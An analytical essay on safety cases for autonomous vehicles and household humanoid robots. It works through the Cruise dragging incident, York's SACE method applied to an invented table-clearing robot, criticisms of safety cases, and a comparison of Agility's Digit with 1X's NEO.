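A safety case relies on the minimal risk condition because engineers can't list every situation a car will meet. If every unforeseen situation can end in a safe stop, the argument doesn't need the list. Suppose unforeseen situations arise at a rate u, and the car recognises with probability d that it should stop. Let a be the chance that someone gets hurt when it stops, including on the way to the stopping place, and b the chance when it carries on. Then

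risk from unforeseen situations = u × [d × a + (1 − d) × b].

Suppose, using invented figures, that such a situation arises once in 1,000 hours and that the car recognises 99% of them and stops. If carrying on injures someone one time in 100 and stopping does so one time in 10,000, the car causes about one injury in 5 million hours. If stopping is as dangerous as carrying on, the car causes one injury in 100,000 hours, the same rate as with no fallback. The whole benefit of the fallback therefore depends on stopping rarely injuring anyone in situations that nobody has described.

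The risk from the fallback was not small in San Francisco, even though the car had only one task. The fallback exists for moments when the software can't make sense of the scene, but the software had to know where the pedestrian was to choose between an emergency stop and a pull-over, and it relied on the same perception that had just lost track of her. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash, so the problem was an insufficiency of the kind the SOTIF standard covers. The wheel check that finally stopped the car worked better because it didn't depend on recognising a person.

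Road miles could not have revealed much about this weakness. By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. That record can be evidence of good driving, but it includes almost no cases that show what the car does after running someone over.

Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, when the pull-over was already under way. Stationary robotaxis block traffic, and Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for that, but when a car has just hit someone, a blocked lane is clearly the lesser harm.

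### Robots that fall when they stop

"Stay still until you know more" is a sound rule for a car because a stopped car stays put without effort. Humanoid and four-legged robots need continuous active control to keep their balance even when standing still, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). Novanta is a supplier helping to write an ISO standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which a later section discusses.

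Braking takes energy out of a moving car, whereas cutting the power to a standing two-legged robot releases energy. A rough estimate treats the robot as a rigid, uniform rod of height L tipping over about its feet. The energy it loses in falling becomes rotation, so the top of the rod reaches the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

For a robot 1.6 metres tall, that is about 6.9 metres per second, or 15 mph. It could fall in any direction, so the area at risk is a circle with a radius of 1.6 metres, or about 8 square metres. A real robot's knees and hips would buckle, which changes the speed and the reach, but someone standing beside it would still be in danger. An emergency stop button that cuts the power could therefore cause the injury that the person pressing it was trying to prevent.

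Warehouse robots usually avoid this problem because they roll on wheels and stop when a person comes too close. At a 2025 trade show, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, argued that this approach doesn't transfer easily because avoiding contact is a poor safety principle for a machine whose value lies in touching things (Tech Briefs, 2025). She also listed payload control as an unsolved problem, and it matters even for robots that can't fall over.

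### End states that depend on the task

The kitchen robot's wheels keep it upright without power. Whether it can stop safely depends on what it is doing.

| Interrupted task | What a frozen robot leaves behind | Safer end state |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the worktop | A damp cloth | Any position |
| Carrying a pan of hot oil | The pan in mid-air, where someone can walk into it | The pan on a cold ring at the back of the hob |
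| Frying onions | A lit burner under a pan nobody is stirring | The burner off |
| Steadying someone getting out of a chair | A person half standing, with their weight on a rigid arm | The person sitting down again |
| Cleaning the oven with a caustic spray | Caustic foam within a child's reach | The foam wiped away and the bottle shut |

Even "freeze" could mean holding position under power, locking the joints with brakes, or switching off. If the robot switches off without brakes, the arm sags and tips the oil out. If the brakes lock while a person is leaning on the arm, the arm can't follow their movement or lower them back into the chair.

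The right end state also changes during a task. The robot can stop anywhere before it lifts the pan, but it has no convenient place to stop while carrying it. The end state also depends on which parts of the robot still work, because a robot with a failed elbow may be unable to put the pan down. Cruise needed different stops for different malfunctions, even though its cars only drove. If the kitchen robot had 50 tasks with four stages each, and five levels of remaining ability, its maker would have to consider 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 combinations. Many would share an end state, but a new task invented by a user could need one that nobody has considered.

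In the formula above, a is the chance of injury from stopping. On the road, engineers can try to establish that a is low across all situations. For the kitchen robot, a differs from task to task, and the tasks are unknown. The stopping fallback was supposed to make a complete list unnecessary, but engineers would need a list of tasks to show that stopping is safe.

### What a robot maker could do instead

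A wide, heavy base on wheels prevents falls, and brakes that lock when the power fails keep the arm from sagging, but neither stops oil that is already in the air. A robot with this base can't climb stairs and may not fit between a table and a wall. The extra weight also makes it more dangerous if it rolls into someone.

A lighter robot that exerts less force can do less harm in a fall or a collision. Halving the mass halves the energy released in a fall, but the top of the rod still lands at the same speed, because the formula for that speed doesn't include mass. However, a light, weak robot can't lift a full casserole or support much of a person's weight, and limiting its force doesn't protect people from hot oil or caustic foam.

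A two-legged robot could lower itself to the floor in a controlled collapse by bending its knees. It would need reserve power and working joints, and it would have to act quickly, because a 1.6-metre rod that starts one degree off vertical reaches the floor in about 1.7 seconds. A controlled collapse is therefore a much better answer to a failed main battery than to a failed controller. The robot could also land on a crawling child, and it can't safely go down with a pan in its hand.

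Putting the load down first is the most natural answer for a pan, and probably the most useful of these measures, but it requires the robot to keep moving after something has gone wrong, as the Cruise car did. The car pulled over to reach a better place before stopping, and this failed because its software misjudged what was around it. A robot that had lost track of a toddler could make the same kind of mistake while swinging a pan towards the worktop.

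The maker could reduce that danger by having the robot choose where to set the pan down before lifting it, while its cameras and arm are working normally, and by allowing only routes that pass close to a free surface. In a cluttered kitchen, the robot would often have to refuse the task or make several trips. It could also hold the pan still while a remote operator checked the room. A five-second hold is tolerable with a pan, but much less so with a person halfway out of a chair.

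Finally, the robot could refuse any task that has no safe exit. This would restore the logic of the safety case, because every accepted task would have a safe end state. The maker might not need to list the tasks. It could instead define a few approved exits, such as "gripper empty, heat off and nobody leaning on the arm", and have the robot accept a new task only if it can reach one of them within a few seconds from every stage of the task. A short list of exits might cover many tasks, much as a short list of physical safeguards covered many types of harm.

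Someone still has to work out whether an unfamiliar task meets that condition, and the answer can change after the robot has started. The later section on instruction checks covers this problem. Refusal also does the most harm to the people who might need the robot most. For example, the robot would wipe the worktop for someone who can't get out of a chair alone, but it wouldn't help them stand up.

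## An assurance argument for one kitchen task, built with York's method

Clearing the table is one of the easier tasks to interrupt safely, because the robot can usually put a plate back where it found it. That makes it a reasonable first task for a complete assurance argument. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the University of York's method for writing such an argument for machines that make decisions without direct human control. UL 4600 lists topics for a safety case to address, whereas SACE also provides templates in goal structuring notation (GSN) that show how the claims fit together.

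### From operating context to verification

SACE starts with the operating context, which has three parts. The autonomous capabilities are what the machine does without a person. The operational domain model (ODM) describes the surroundings, including the people and objects in them. The operating scenarios are the sequences of actions and events that can occur when the machine uses its capabilities there. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, an office robot delivers parcels but can't load them, so a person remains responsible for loading them safely.

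The ODM is similar to the operational design domain (ODD) used for cars. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins chose a new term because engineers define ODDs in conflicting ways. Some definitions include limits on the machine's behaviour, which Osborne and Hawkins think belong in the safety requirements.

Deciding how much detail to include in the model is hard. If it lists doors but not their material, engineers may overlook that a laser scanner may miss a glass one, but a model that lists every property of every object is too large to analyse. Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting with a rough model and adding detail only when the safety analysis needs it. For example, moisture might matter because it makes the floor slippery or because it blurs a camera, and the engineers can't tell which until they know the robot's tasks,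 tyres and camera.

After defining the context, the engineers identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which sets out how the machine must behave to keep the risk acceptable. They divide the concept's requirements among the parts of the design, justify the design and look for new hazards that it creates. The remaining stages cover operation outside the defined context, and verification by testing, mathematical proof or both. Engineers repeat earlier stages whenever a later one reveals something new. SACE covers only work done before deployment, so the maker needs a separate process to manage safety afterwards.

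When a machine-learned component must meet a requirement, engineers can use SACE's companion, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, illustrate it with a model that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose are dangerous. Clinicians made large changes in 3% of cases, but the model would have made them in 35%. After the developers gave the model information about the change in dose, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, the figure fell to 8% on the same cases. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so the developers would have to justify the difference in the safety case or add a check on the model's output.

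### The operating context of one dinner table

The claim to support is that the kitchen robot clears dishes from the table in this kitchen at acceptable risk. The household and all the figures below are invented.

| Part of the context | Entry for this kitchen |
|---|---|
| Autonomous capabilities | Moves plates, bowls, cups and cutlery, one at a time, from the table to the worktop by the sink; does not lift sharp knives or anything over one kilogram |
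| Operational domain model | One lit room with a dry tiled floor; two adults, a four-year-old and a cat; the family's own crockery, including clear glasses |
| Operating scenarios | Everyone has left the table; someone is still eating; the child grabs a plate the robot is lifting; the cat crosses the robot's path; a parent calls the robot away halfway through |

The child and the adults have separate entries because the same bump could hurt the child more. Hawkins and colleagues recommend the same distinction for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area.

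The engineers then break each scenario into steps and mark where the robot has to make a decision, such as whether to lift a mug. For each combination of what is in the mug and what the robot believes, they list the possible actions and their outcomes.

| In the mug | Robot's belief | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot tea | Hot tea | Leaves it | Safe |
| Hot tea | Hot tea | Lifts it | Hazardous: a spill could scald someone |
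| Hot tea | Empty | Lifts it | Hazardous: a spill could scald someone |
| Hot tea | Empty | Leaves it | Safe by luck |
| Empty | Hot tea | Leaves it | Safe, but the mug stays on the table |
| Empty | Empty | Lifts it | Safe |

Both hazardous rows describe the same hazardous scenario, in which the robot is clearing the table and lifts a mug of hot tea. SACE leaves the robot's belief out of the scenario because a wrong belief is only one possible cause of the lift. The robot could also recognise the tea and lift the mug anyway, which better perception would not prevent.

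Once they have a design, the engineers use guidewords to find failures it could introduce. The guideword "part of" might lead someone to ask what happens if the camera sees only the handle of a sharp knife under a napkin. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems, because a believable mistake is harder for the rest of the system to catch.

Someone also has to decide what "acceptable risk" means, because SACE treats it as an input. Hawkins and colleagues report that the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards for driverless cars, such as being safer than the average human driver, and none won a majority. Suppose the maker and the parents agree on a limit of one injury needing medical treatment per 100,000 clearings. If the family clears the table 1,000 times a year, that is one such injury in 100 years. The four-year-old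 has no say in this limit, although a spill could hurt her most.

### The argument and a defeater

The top claim now has a context and a limit on risk. Five sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| G1: The operating context includes everything in this kitchen that affects the safety of clearing dishes | A survey of the room, an interview with the parents, and recordings of 40 meals compared with the scenario list |
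| G2: The engineers have identified the hazardous scenarios | Decision tables, simulations and a review by someone outside the design team |
| G3: If the robot meets its safety requirements, the risk stays within the limit | A risk calculation covering all the hazardous scenarios |
| G4: The robot meets its safety requirements | Tests of the limits on force and speed, and an AMLAS argument for the model that checks cups for liquid |
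| G5: The robot stays safe if conditions leave the operating context | Trials in which conditions change while the robot is clearing |

G1 to G4 cover operation within the context, and G5 covers operation outside it. SACE also marks where a reader needs a separate argument for confidence. G2 is one such place, because a hazard missing from the list would also be missing from the calculation and the tests.

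One safety requirement might read: "While the robot is clearing the table, when a cup contains liquid, the robot shall leave the cup where it is." Suppose a separate learned model checks each cup, and the robot's vision-language-action model may lift only the cups that the checking model approves. The maker presents 3,000 cups of liquid in this kitchen or a copy of it, and the robot lifts none. The maker can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the robot would lift fewer than one in 1,000 such cups.

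If one clearing in ten involves a hot drink, 100,000 clearings involve 10,000 hot drinks, and the robot might lift up to ten of them. If one lift in 50 scalds someone badly enough to need treatment, the expected number of such scalds is 0.2. Hot drinks would then account for a fifth of the permitted risk, leaving the rest for broken glass, collisions and other hazards. The one-in-50 figure is an assumption, and the maker would need spill tests to support it.

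G5 requires the robot to detect when the context no longer applies. It has no sensor for a wet floor, but it could treat wheel slip as a sign of one, much as an example car from Hawkins and colleagues uses its windscreen-wiper sensor to judge whether rain is too heavy. The sign may come late, because the robot would already be sliding on the water. A visiting toddler who keeps running in and out could also make the robot stop and start repeatedly. To prevent this, Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the machine as outside its domain for a minimum period. The robot could put down its plate and wait until the toddler had been gone for five minutes.

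A defeater is a reason the argument might still fail, which the author records and tries to answer. For example, a visitor might leave coffee in a travel mug with a lid, so the model detects no liquid and the robot lifts the mug. The 3,000 tests don't answer this defeater if they used only open cups from the family's cupboard.

The maker could answer this defeater by reversing the rule, so that the robot lifts a cup only when its camera can see the bottom. The robot would then leave lidded mugs alone, and some empty cups with napkins stuffed inside. The maker would have to repeat the tests, because the earlier ones checked a different rule. The new tests should include milky drinks in white mugs, since the model could mistake the surface of the drink for the bottom.

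### "Does what the household asks"

If the top claim is changed to "the kitchen robot does what the household asks at acceptable risk", many of the boxes become impossible to fill, even though the robot, kitchen and family stay the same.

| Box | Can the maker still fill it? |
|---|---|
| Autonomous capabilities | No. The family chooses the tasks later |
| Operational domain model | Partly. The room and residents are known, but the relevant objects and properties depend on the task |
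| Operating scenarios | No. They have no steps or end point until someone gives an instruction |
| Hazardous scenarios | Only for decisions common to many tasks, such as how close to pass a person |
| Safety requirements | Only general ones, such as limits on force and speed |
| Verification | Only for the general requirements, because there is no complete set of tasks to sample |
| Operation outside the context | Only for physical conditions, because no request counts as outside |

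The empty capabilities box is the main problem. An incomplete list of scenarios need not defeat the argument, because Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street. They rely partly on resilience, the machine's ability to adapt safely to events nobody anticipated. But engineers know that a car will be driving, and they have no equivalent description of what a general-purpose robot will be doing.

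The last row is especially awkward because the broader claim removes a safeguard when it is needed more. The dish-clearing robot has a clear reason to refuse to fetch medicine, because that task is outside its capabilities. If its context is "whatever the household asks", the same request falls within that context, so the robot loses that reason to refuse.

A maker could try to fill the capabilities box with a finite list of movements, such as lifting, carrying, pouring and wiping. The list would support some general requirements, but the danger of lifting depends on whether the robot is lifting a cushion or a pan of hot oil. Osborne and Hawkins keep the domain model manageable by leaving out details that don't matter for the robot's tasks. If the tasks are unknown, the maker has to model every property of every household object or wait for the instruction. Osborne and Hawkins reject modeling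 everything even for robots with known tasks, because it can lead engineers to overbuild the machine.

### Small domains with their own guards

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes relying as little as possible on the learned model and surrounding it with guards, simpler components that can override it, like the wrist monitor described earlier. A backup guard can provide strong assurance only if it does not depend on the model's learned perception. However, a conventionally engineered guard may intervene too often or too crudely, for example by braking hard.

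Their remedy is several backup guards, each designed for a small set of conditions called a micro-ODD. In traffic, radar and emergency braking might be enough. On a motorway, a different guard could sense further ahead and control the car's speed. A detector identifies the current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard.

The kitchen robot could have one guard for working at the table and another for working near the hob. At the table, the guard would limit the load and the arm's speed, and lower the load onto the table if the robot exceeded either limit. Near the hob, an infrared sensor would measure surface temperatures, and the guard would pull the arm back from anything too hot. The table guard would be useful for clearing plates, wiping up crumbs or laying out cutlery. The main attraction of micro-ODDs for an open task set is that the number of guards would depend on how many situations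 need a different response, which should be much smaller than the number of tasks.

The detector then becomes critical. Let e be the chance that it selects the wrong guard, and m the chance that the right guard misses a dangerous movement. If the wrong guard stops nothing, the share of dangerous movements that get through is

e + (1 − e) × m.

With m at 0.1% and e at 1%, about 1.1% get through, 11 times as many as with a perfect detector. The wrong guard could also cause harm itself. If the table guard took over at the hob, it might lower a plastic bowl onto a hot ring.

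Bloomfield and Rushby expect the detector's task to be fairly simple and think it might not need AI. That seems plausible for telling a hob from a table, since both stay in known places, but detecting a nearby child is harder. A micro-ODD also needs a guard that can detect the danger, which rules out errands like fetching tablets unless the maker relies on a learned model to check them.

### General-purpose models in a known context

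*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream work, such as the dish-clearing argument, assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. Upstream work examines a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen an application, for example by testing whether it explains how to make bombs.

The kitchen robot needs both if its maker builds it on a general-purpose model. Habli and colleagues connect them in the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Its top level is an ethical argument about benefits, harms, fairness and people's control over their own lives. A system safety argument based on SACE supports the ethical argument, and arguments about the models sit below that. These use AMLAS for a model with a specific purpose, and evidence about capabilities and safeguards for a general-purpose model. An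 argument for a specific model can also draw on the argument for the general-purpose model it came from.

In the dish-clearing case, the supplier of the general-purpose model might show that the model refuses to help poison someone. That evidence is useful, but it does not show that the robot can recognise tea in a mug, so the maker still needs the tests with cups. The ethical argument would also cover whether the people who bear the risk benefit, which the limit on injuries leaves out. The parents get a clear table, but a spill could scald their child, who gets little from it.

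Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and still need independent scrutiny. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) build on the BIG argument for companies that put closed models into safety-critical products. They point out that the way developers build these models can be more complex than established, context-specific methods were designed to handle.

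This work helps a maker use a general-purpose model for a known purpose, but it is less helpful when the purpose is open. Habli and colleagues recommend assessing the safety risk as soon as the deployment context is defined. In the kitchen, that happens only when the user gives an instruction, so the assessment would have to come between the instruction and the robot's first movement.

### Criticisms of safety cases

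Some critics doubt that safety cases work well even for conventional machines. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after accidents of their own. Regulators set safety goals and left companies to argue how they would meet them. This lets companies use new technology, but a company can produce a persuasive document without making its machine safer.

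The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that preparing the case had become a paperwork exercise. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call this failure "paper safety". A kitchen robot that had cleared a thousand tables without an accident could easily encourage the same assumption.

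Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that a machine is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret ambiguous evidence favourably. She prefers analysis that tries to show how the machine could be unsafe.

Defeaters partly answer this criticism, because the author has to look for reasons the argument might be wrong. But an author can choose defeaters that are easy to answer. The lidded mug, for example, led to a fairly simple rule change. A defeater that is harder to answer is that the four-year-old may start handing plates to the robot because she enjoys helping. This would bring her hands close to the gripper at every meal, and a rule about cups would not help.

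An independent reviewer is more likely to raise inconvenient objections. SACE requires an independent review of the design, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that for high-risk systems the reviewer may need to come from another organisation. The reviewer should be able to use the robot, preferably in a home with a child, because the maker's documents probably won't show what the child will do. Independence also depends on who pays the reviewer and whether the reviewer can delay the launch.

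Researchers working on advanced AI have suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues (2026) object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. They prefer a safety case that developers build from the start of development, so that it can influence the design. Starting early is a good answer to the charge of paper safety, but it doesn't remove the developers' incentive to find the machine safe.

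The lack of evidence for safety cases is the hardest criticism to answer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. Accident records are difficult to interpret because industries often introduced safety cases alongside new rules and equipment. A more direct test would give several teams the same robot design with ten planted flaws. Half the teams would write a safety case with defeaters, and the others would spend the same time searching for hazards without writing one. Counting the flaws each team found would show whether writing the argument helps engineers notice what is wrong with the robot, though not whether safety cases prevent injuries.

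## Digit in a guarded work area and NEO in the home

The argument for clearing one dinner table worked because its author could fix the task and the room. Two companies now have to decide how far to limit the tasks and surroundings of real humanoid robots. Agility Robotics, based in Oregon, uses its robot Digit for a few set jobs behind barriers in factories and warehouses. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, has sold its robot NEO since October 2025 for use in private homes, where barriers would keep it from doing its job.

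### Digit's workcell

Digit was working at nine customer sites in September 2026 and had logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The customers include the logistics company GXO and the parts manufacturer Schaeffler. Each job is simple to describe. At one Schaeffler factory, for example, Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, and each trip takes about a minute.

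Every Digit in the field works inside a "workcell", a space separated from employees by physical barriers, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. An Agility interviewee says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the barriers are about waist high.

Agility added its other protections in stages. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then connected the robot to an external safety controller, but Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed. The company therefore moved the controller on board in the form of a safety PLC (programmable logic controller). This small industrial computer can step in when the main control system makes a mistake. Agility also gave staff a handheld pendant they could use to intervene. It judged that these protections still could not guarantee the safety of people around the robot, so it kept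 the barriers.

### What the safety rating covers

The PLC provides safety functions that meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, defines performance levels from a to e, with e the strictest. Level d covers safety functions with a dangerous failure rate between one per ten million hours and one per million hours.

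Digit also has an emergency stop button, a protocol for sending safety signals reliably between its components, and a category 1 stop. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling.

Digit's field record is far too short to confirm the rating. Even if none of the 65,000 hours included a dangerous failure, the formula from the Waymo section would show only that the rate is below about one in 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence. Engineers therefore have to support level d with component data and design analysis. The rating also covers only the safety functions, not whether Digit's main control system makes good decisions about where to walk or what to lift.

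The barriers make Digit's decisions matter less for safety. If Digit drops a basket or walks the wrong way in a workcell with no one inside, it may damage the stock but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The remaining danger is mostly to people who enter, such as a technician clearing a jam, and to anyone close enough to be hit by a robot or load falling over a waist-high barrier.

### The integrator's risk assessment

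Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* lists ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, among the standards relevant to Digit. ISO revised the standard in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application, which includes the gripper, the load, the other machines and the space around them. Part 2 assigns the risk assessment to the integrator, the organisation that combines these for a particular job. This may be the robot's maker, the customer or a specialist company.

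The 2025 edition uses the term "collaborative application" and drops "collaborative robot", because the same arm may be safe beside a worker when it moves foam blocks but not when it holds a blade.

For the Schaeffler job, an integrator would start the risk assessment with the basket, the press, the conveyor and the route between them. The assessment would also cover people's tasks, such as cleaning, maintenance and freeing a stuck basket. The integrator would then reduce the risks, for example with a gate that stops the robot when opened, and check that the measures work. If Digit were given a different job, the integrator would need to revisit the assessment.

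Digit may be physically capable of many other jobs, but the task set in its work area is closed because somebody has to assess each new job before the robot does it. In the kitchen, the user's next instruction to NEO can change the application, and no integrator is present to notice the change.

An outside inspection of Digit had a similarly narrow scope. *Beyond the Hype* describes a field evaluation at an online retailer's warehouse by a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. Such evaluations check mechanical, electric shock and interaction hazards on site. Agility used the result to extend Digit's work from automated sorting shelves to recycling plastic bins. The company also calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", which goes too far, since Agility itself acknowledges that these evaluations are site-specific. Passing one is good evidence about that site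 and some evidence that Agility can prepare another.

### Taking the barriers away

Barriers take up space and limit what Digit can do. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse couldn't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed for "cooperative safety", its term for working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. The claim doesn't cover handing someone an object or helping them stand.

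The robot first has to recognise that something in its path is a person and not, in the McKinsey interviewee's example, a stone pillar, and then respond. Digit 5 can move away, stop, or sit down if someone comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Sitting makes sense for a 129 kg robot because it then has less far to fall. A separate safety controller triggers these responses, as techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports, and lights and sounds warn people of the robot's next movement.

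Removing the barriers makes person detection a safety function, and Digit 5 uses learned models for it. Suppose a worker comes close to the robot ten times an hour. To keep dangerous misses below one in a million hours, the limit for level d, the detector could miss no more than one encounter in ten million. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million encounters without a miss. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would need 300 days to accumulate them. The comparison with level d is loose because performance levels were written for control system failures, not a detector's ordinary mistakes, though either could hurt a worker just as badly.

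Agility proposes to measure how well its safety models perform, including how well the system detects their failures, and to monitor deployed robots for declining performance and unanticipated conditions. These are the right things to measure, but Agility gives no detection rate. The McKinsey interviewee's claim that the company had already solved cooperative safety seems premature, since Agility's chief technology officer still described the safety case as under construction when Digit 5 appeared. NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's safety computer, says the two companies will check its safety software and AI components against several standards before final certification by a third party. Agility expects to offer early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year.

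The company plans to move from factories to restricted areas of hospitals and shops, where trained employees work, then to places open to the public, and eventually to homes. It expects each step to require more evidence. This is a graded claim, but its grades depend mainly on who is near the robot. Each grade would still need a list of permitted tasks, because carrying towels through a hospital corridor is less dangerous than carrying chemicals through it.

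### NEO's narrower promise

NEO is going to homes first. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X reported selling more than 10,000 units within five days of the launch, which was its entire production capacity for the first year. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, the robot can do a range of common chores when it arrives. For other chores, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset controls the robot and teaches it the task. Press reports at the launch said 1X does not allow NEO to handle hot, heavy or sharp objects.

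| | Digit in a workcell | NEO in a home |
|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Employees, on the other side of a barrier | Residents, visitors, children and pets |
| Who decides the tasks | The customer and integrator, in advance | The owner, within 1X's limits |
| Main protection | Barriers and rated stop functions | Low mass, limited force and excluded tasks |
| Help when the robot can't cope | Staff on site with a pendant | A remote operator |

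NEO weighs about 66 pounds (30 kg), less than a quarter as much as Digit 5. If each robot fell like a rigid rod, NEO would release about 250 joules and Digit 5 about 1,150. NEO also moves its joints with synthetic tendons, which limit the force it can exert by accident. Its low weight and tendons provide protection whatever task the owner gives it.

They don't cover the load, however. SlashGear gives NEO's carrying capacity as 55 pounds (25 kg), and dropping that load from one metre also releases about 250 joules. NEO can reportedly lift up to 154 pounds, which requires it to exert considerable force on purpose. Its hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) concludes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

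The only independent test that SlashGear describes supports that view. *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and an operator controlled the robot throughout. One day of demonstrations can't establish how safe NEO is, but it shows that 1X was selling the robot before the company could demonstrate the autonomy it promised. Chief executive Bernt Børnich has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first.

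By mid-2026 there was still no evidence from customers' homes. When 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in April, the finished robots were going to its research laboratory and internal home testing, and the first customer shipments were planned for later in the year. Writing in July in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected the first robots to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators controlling them at first.

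### Testing an exclusion

A rule against handling hot, heavy or sharp objects removes many of the worst hazards in a kitchen, but it protects people only if the robot can recognize those objects.

Weight is the easiest property to check, because the robot can measure the load as it begins to lift. To check for heat, the robot needs a temperature sensor and has to use it before grasping the object. Sharpness is harder to check because the robot usually has to recognise the object. A bread knife is fairly obvious, but the edge of an opened tin or a cracked glass may not be.

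Unloading the dishwasher, one of the chores that SlashGear lists for NEO, shows how an exclusion can conflict with a permitted task. The dishwasher may contain sharp knives among the spoons and, just after a cycle, hot plates. The robot could wait for the plates to cool and leave the knives for a person. To test whether it leaves the knives, 1X could present 3,000 sharp objects in realistic loads and count how many the robot lifts. If it lifted none, 1X could conclude with 95% confidence that the robot lifts fewer than 0.1% of sharp objects in such loads.

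A miss rate of 0.1% might not be low enough. Suppose a home runs 300 dishwasher loads a year with two sharp knives in each. NEO would then pick up a knife by mistake about 0.6 times a year, or 6,000 times a year across 10,000 homes. Most of those knives would end up in a drawer without hurting anyone. To estimate the injuries, 1X would also need to know how NEO holds a knife it has mistaken for a spoon, and how often a child is within reach.

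The tests should also count wrongful refusals. A robot that left all the cutlery in the dishwasher would pass the knife test, but its owner would soon look for a way to turn the rule off.

If 1X enforces the rule only in the learned policy, a remote operator could still pick up a kettle by moving the robot's hand. A check in the motor controller, below both the policy and the operator, would apply to commands from either. Owners can also set no-go zones, which are easier to test than a ban on sharp objects because enforcing them requires only the robot's location.

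Tablets and cleaning fluids are not hot, heavy or sharp, so the exclusion does not cover bringing someone the wrong medicine or leaving bleach beside a child's cup. 1X could add medicines and chemicals to the list, but the robot would have to recognise each addition, and an open task set will keep producing more items to consider excluding.

### A remote operator as a fallback

A person can recognise dangers that no rule covers. An operator would probably see that a child was about to put a hand in the dishwasher, or that a half-full box of tablets didn't belong in the bin. This makes human help attractive for a robot with open-ended tasks. But an operator whom the owner has to book in advance mainly extends the robot's skills. To serve as a fallback, the operator has to be available when something unexpected happens, and the robot has to detect that it needs help.

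The formula for an unexpected situation in the Cruise section can be adapted to show this. Here d is again the chance that the robot recognises the problem, and b the chance of an injury if it carries on. Let w be the chance that someone gets hurt while the robot waits for help, and o the chance that someone gets hurt while the operator is in control. When w and o are small, the risk per unexpected situation is approximately

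d × (w + o) + (1 − d) × b.

If d is 90%, w is one in 10,000, o is one in 1,000 and b is one in 100, the risk is about 0.2%. About half of it comes from the 10% of situations in which the robot never asks for help. An operator who never hurt anyone would reduce the total by only 45%. 1X would therefore need evidence about both how often NEO fails to ask and how well its operators work.

An operator is also too slow to respond to some dangers. If the video delay and the operator's reaction together take 0.7 seconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 35 centimetres before the operator can correct it. Remote help is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether an unlabelled bottle belongs in the fridge, so it works best if the robot refuses tasks it can't safely pause.

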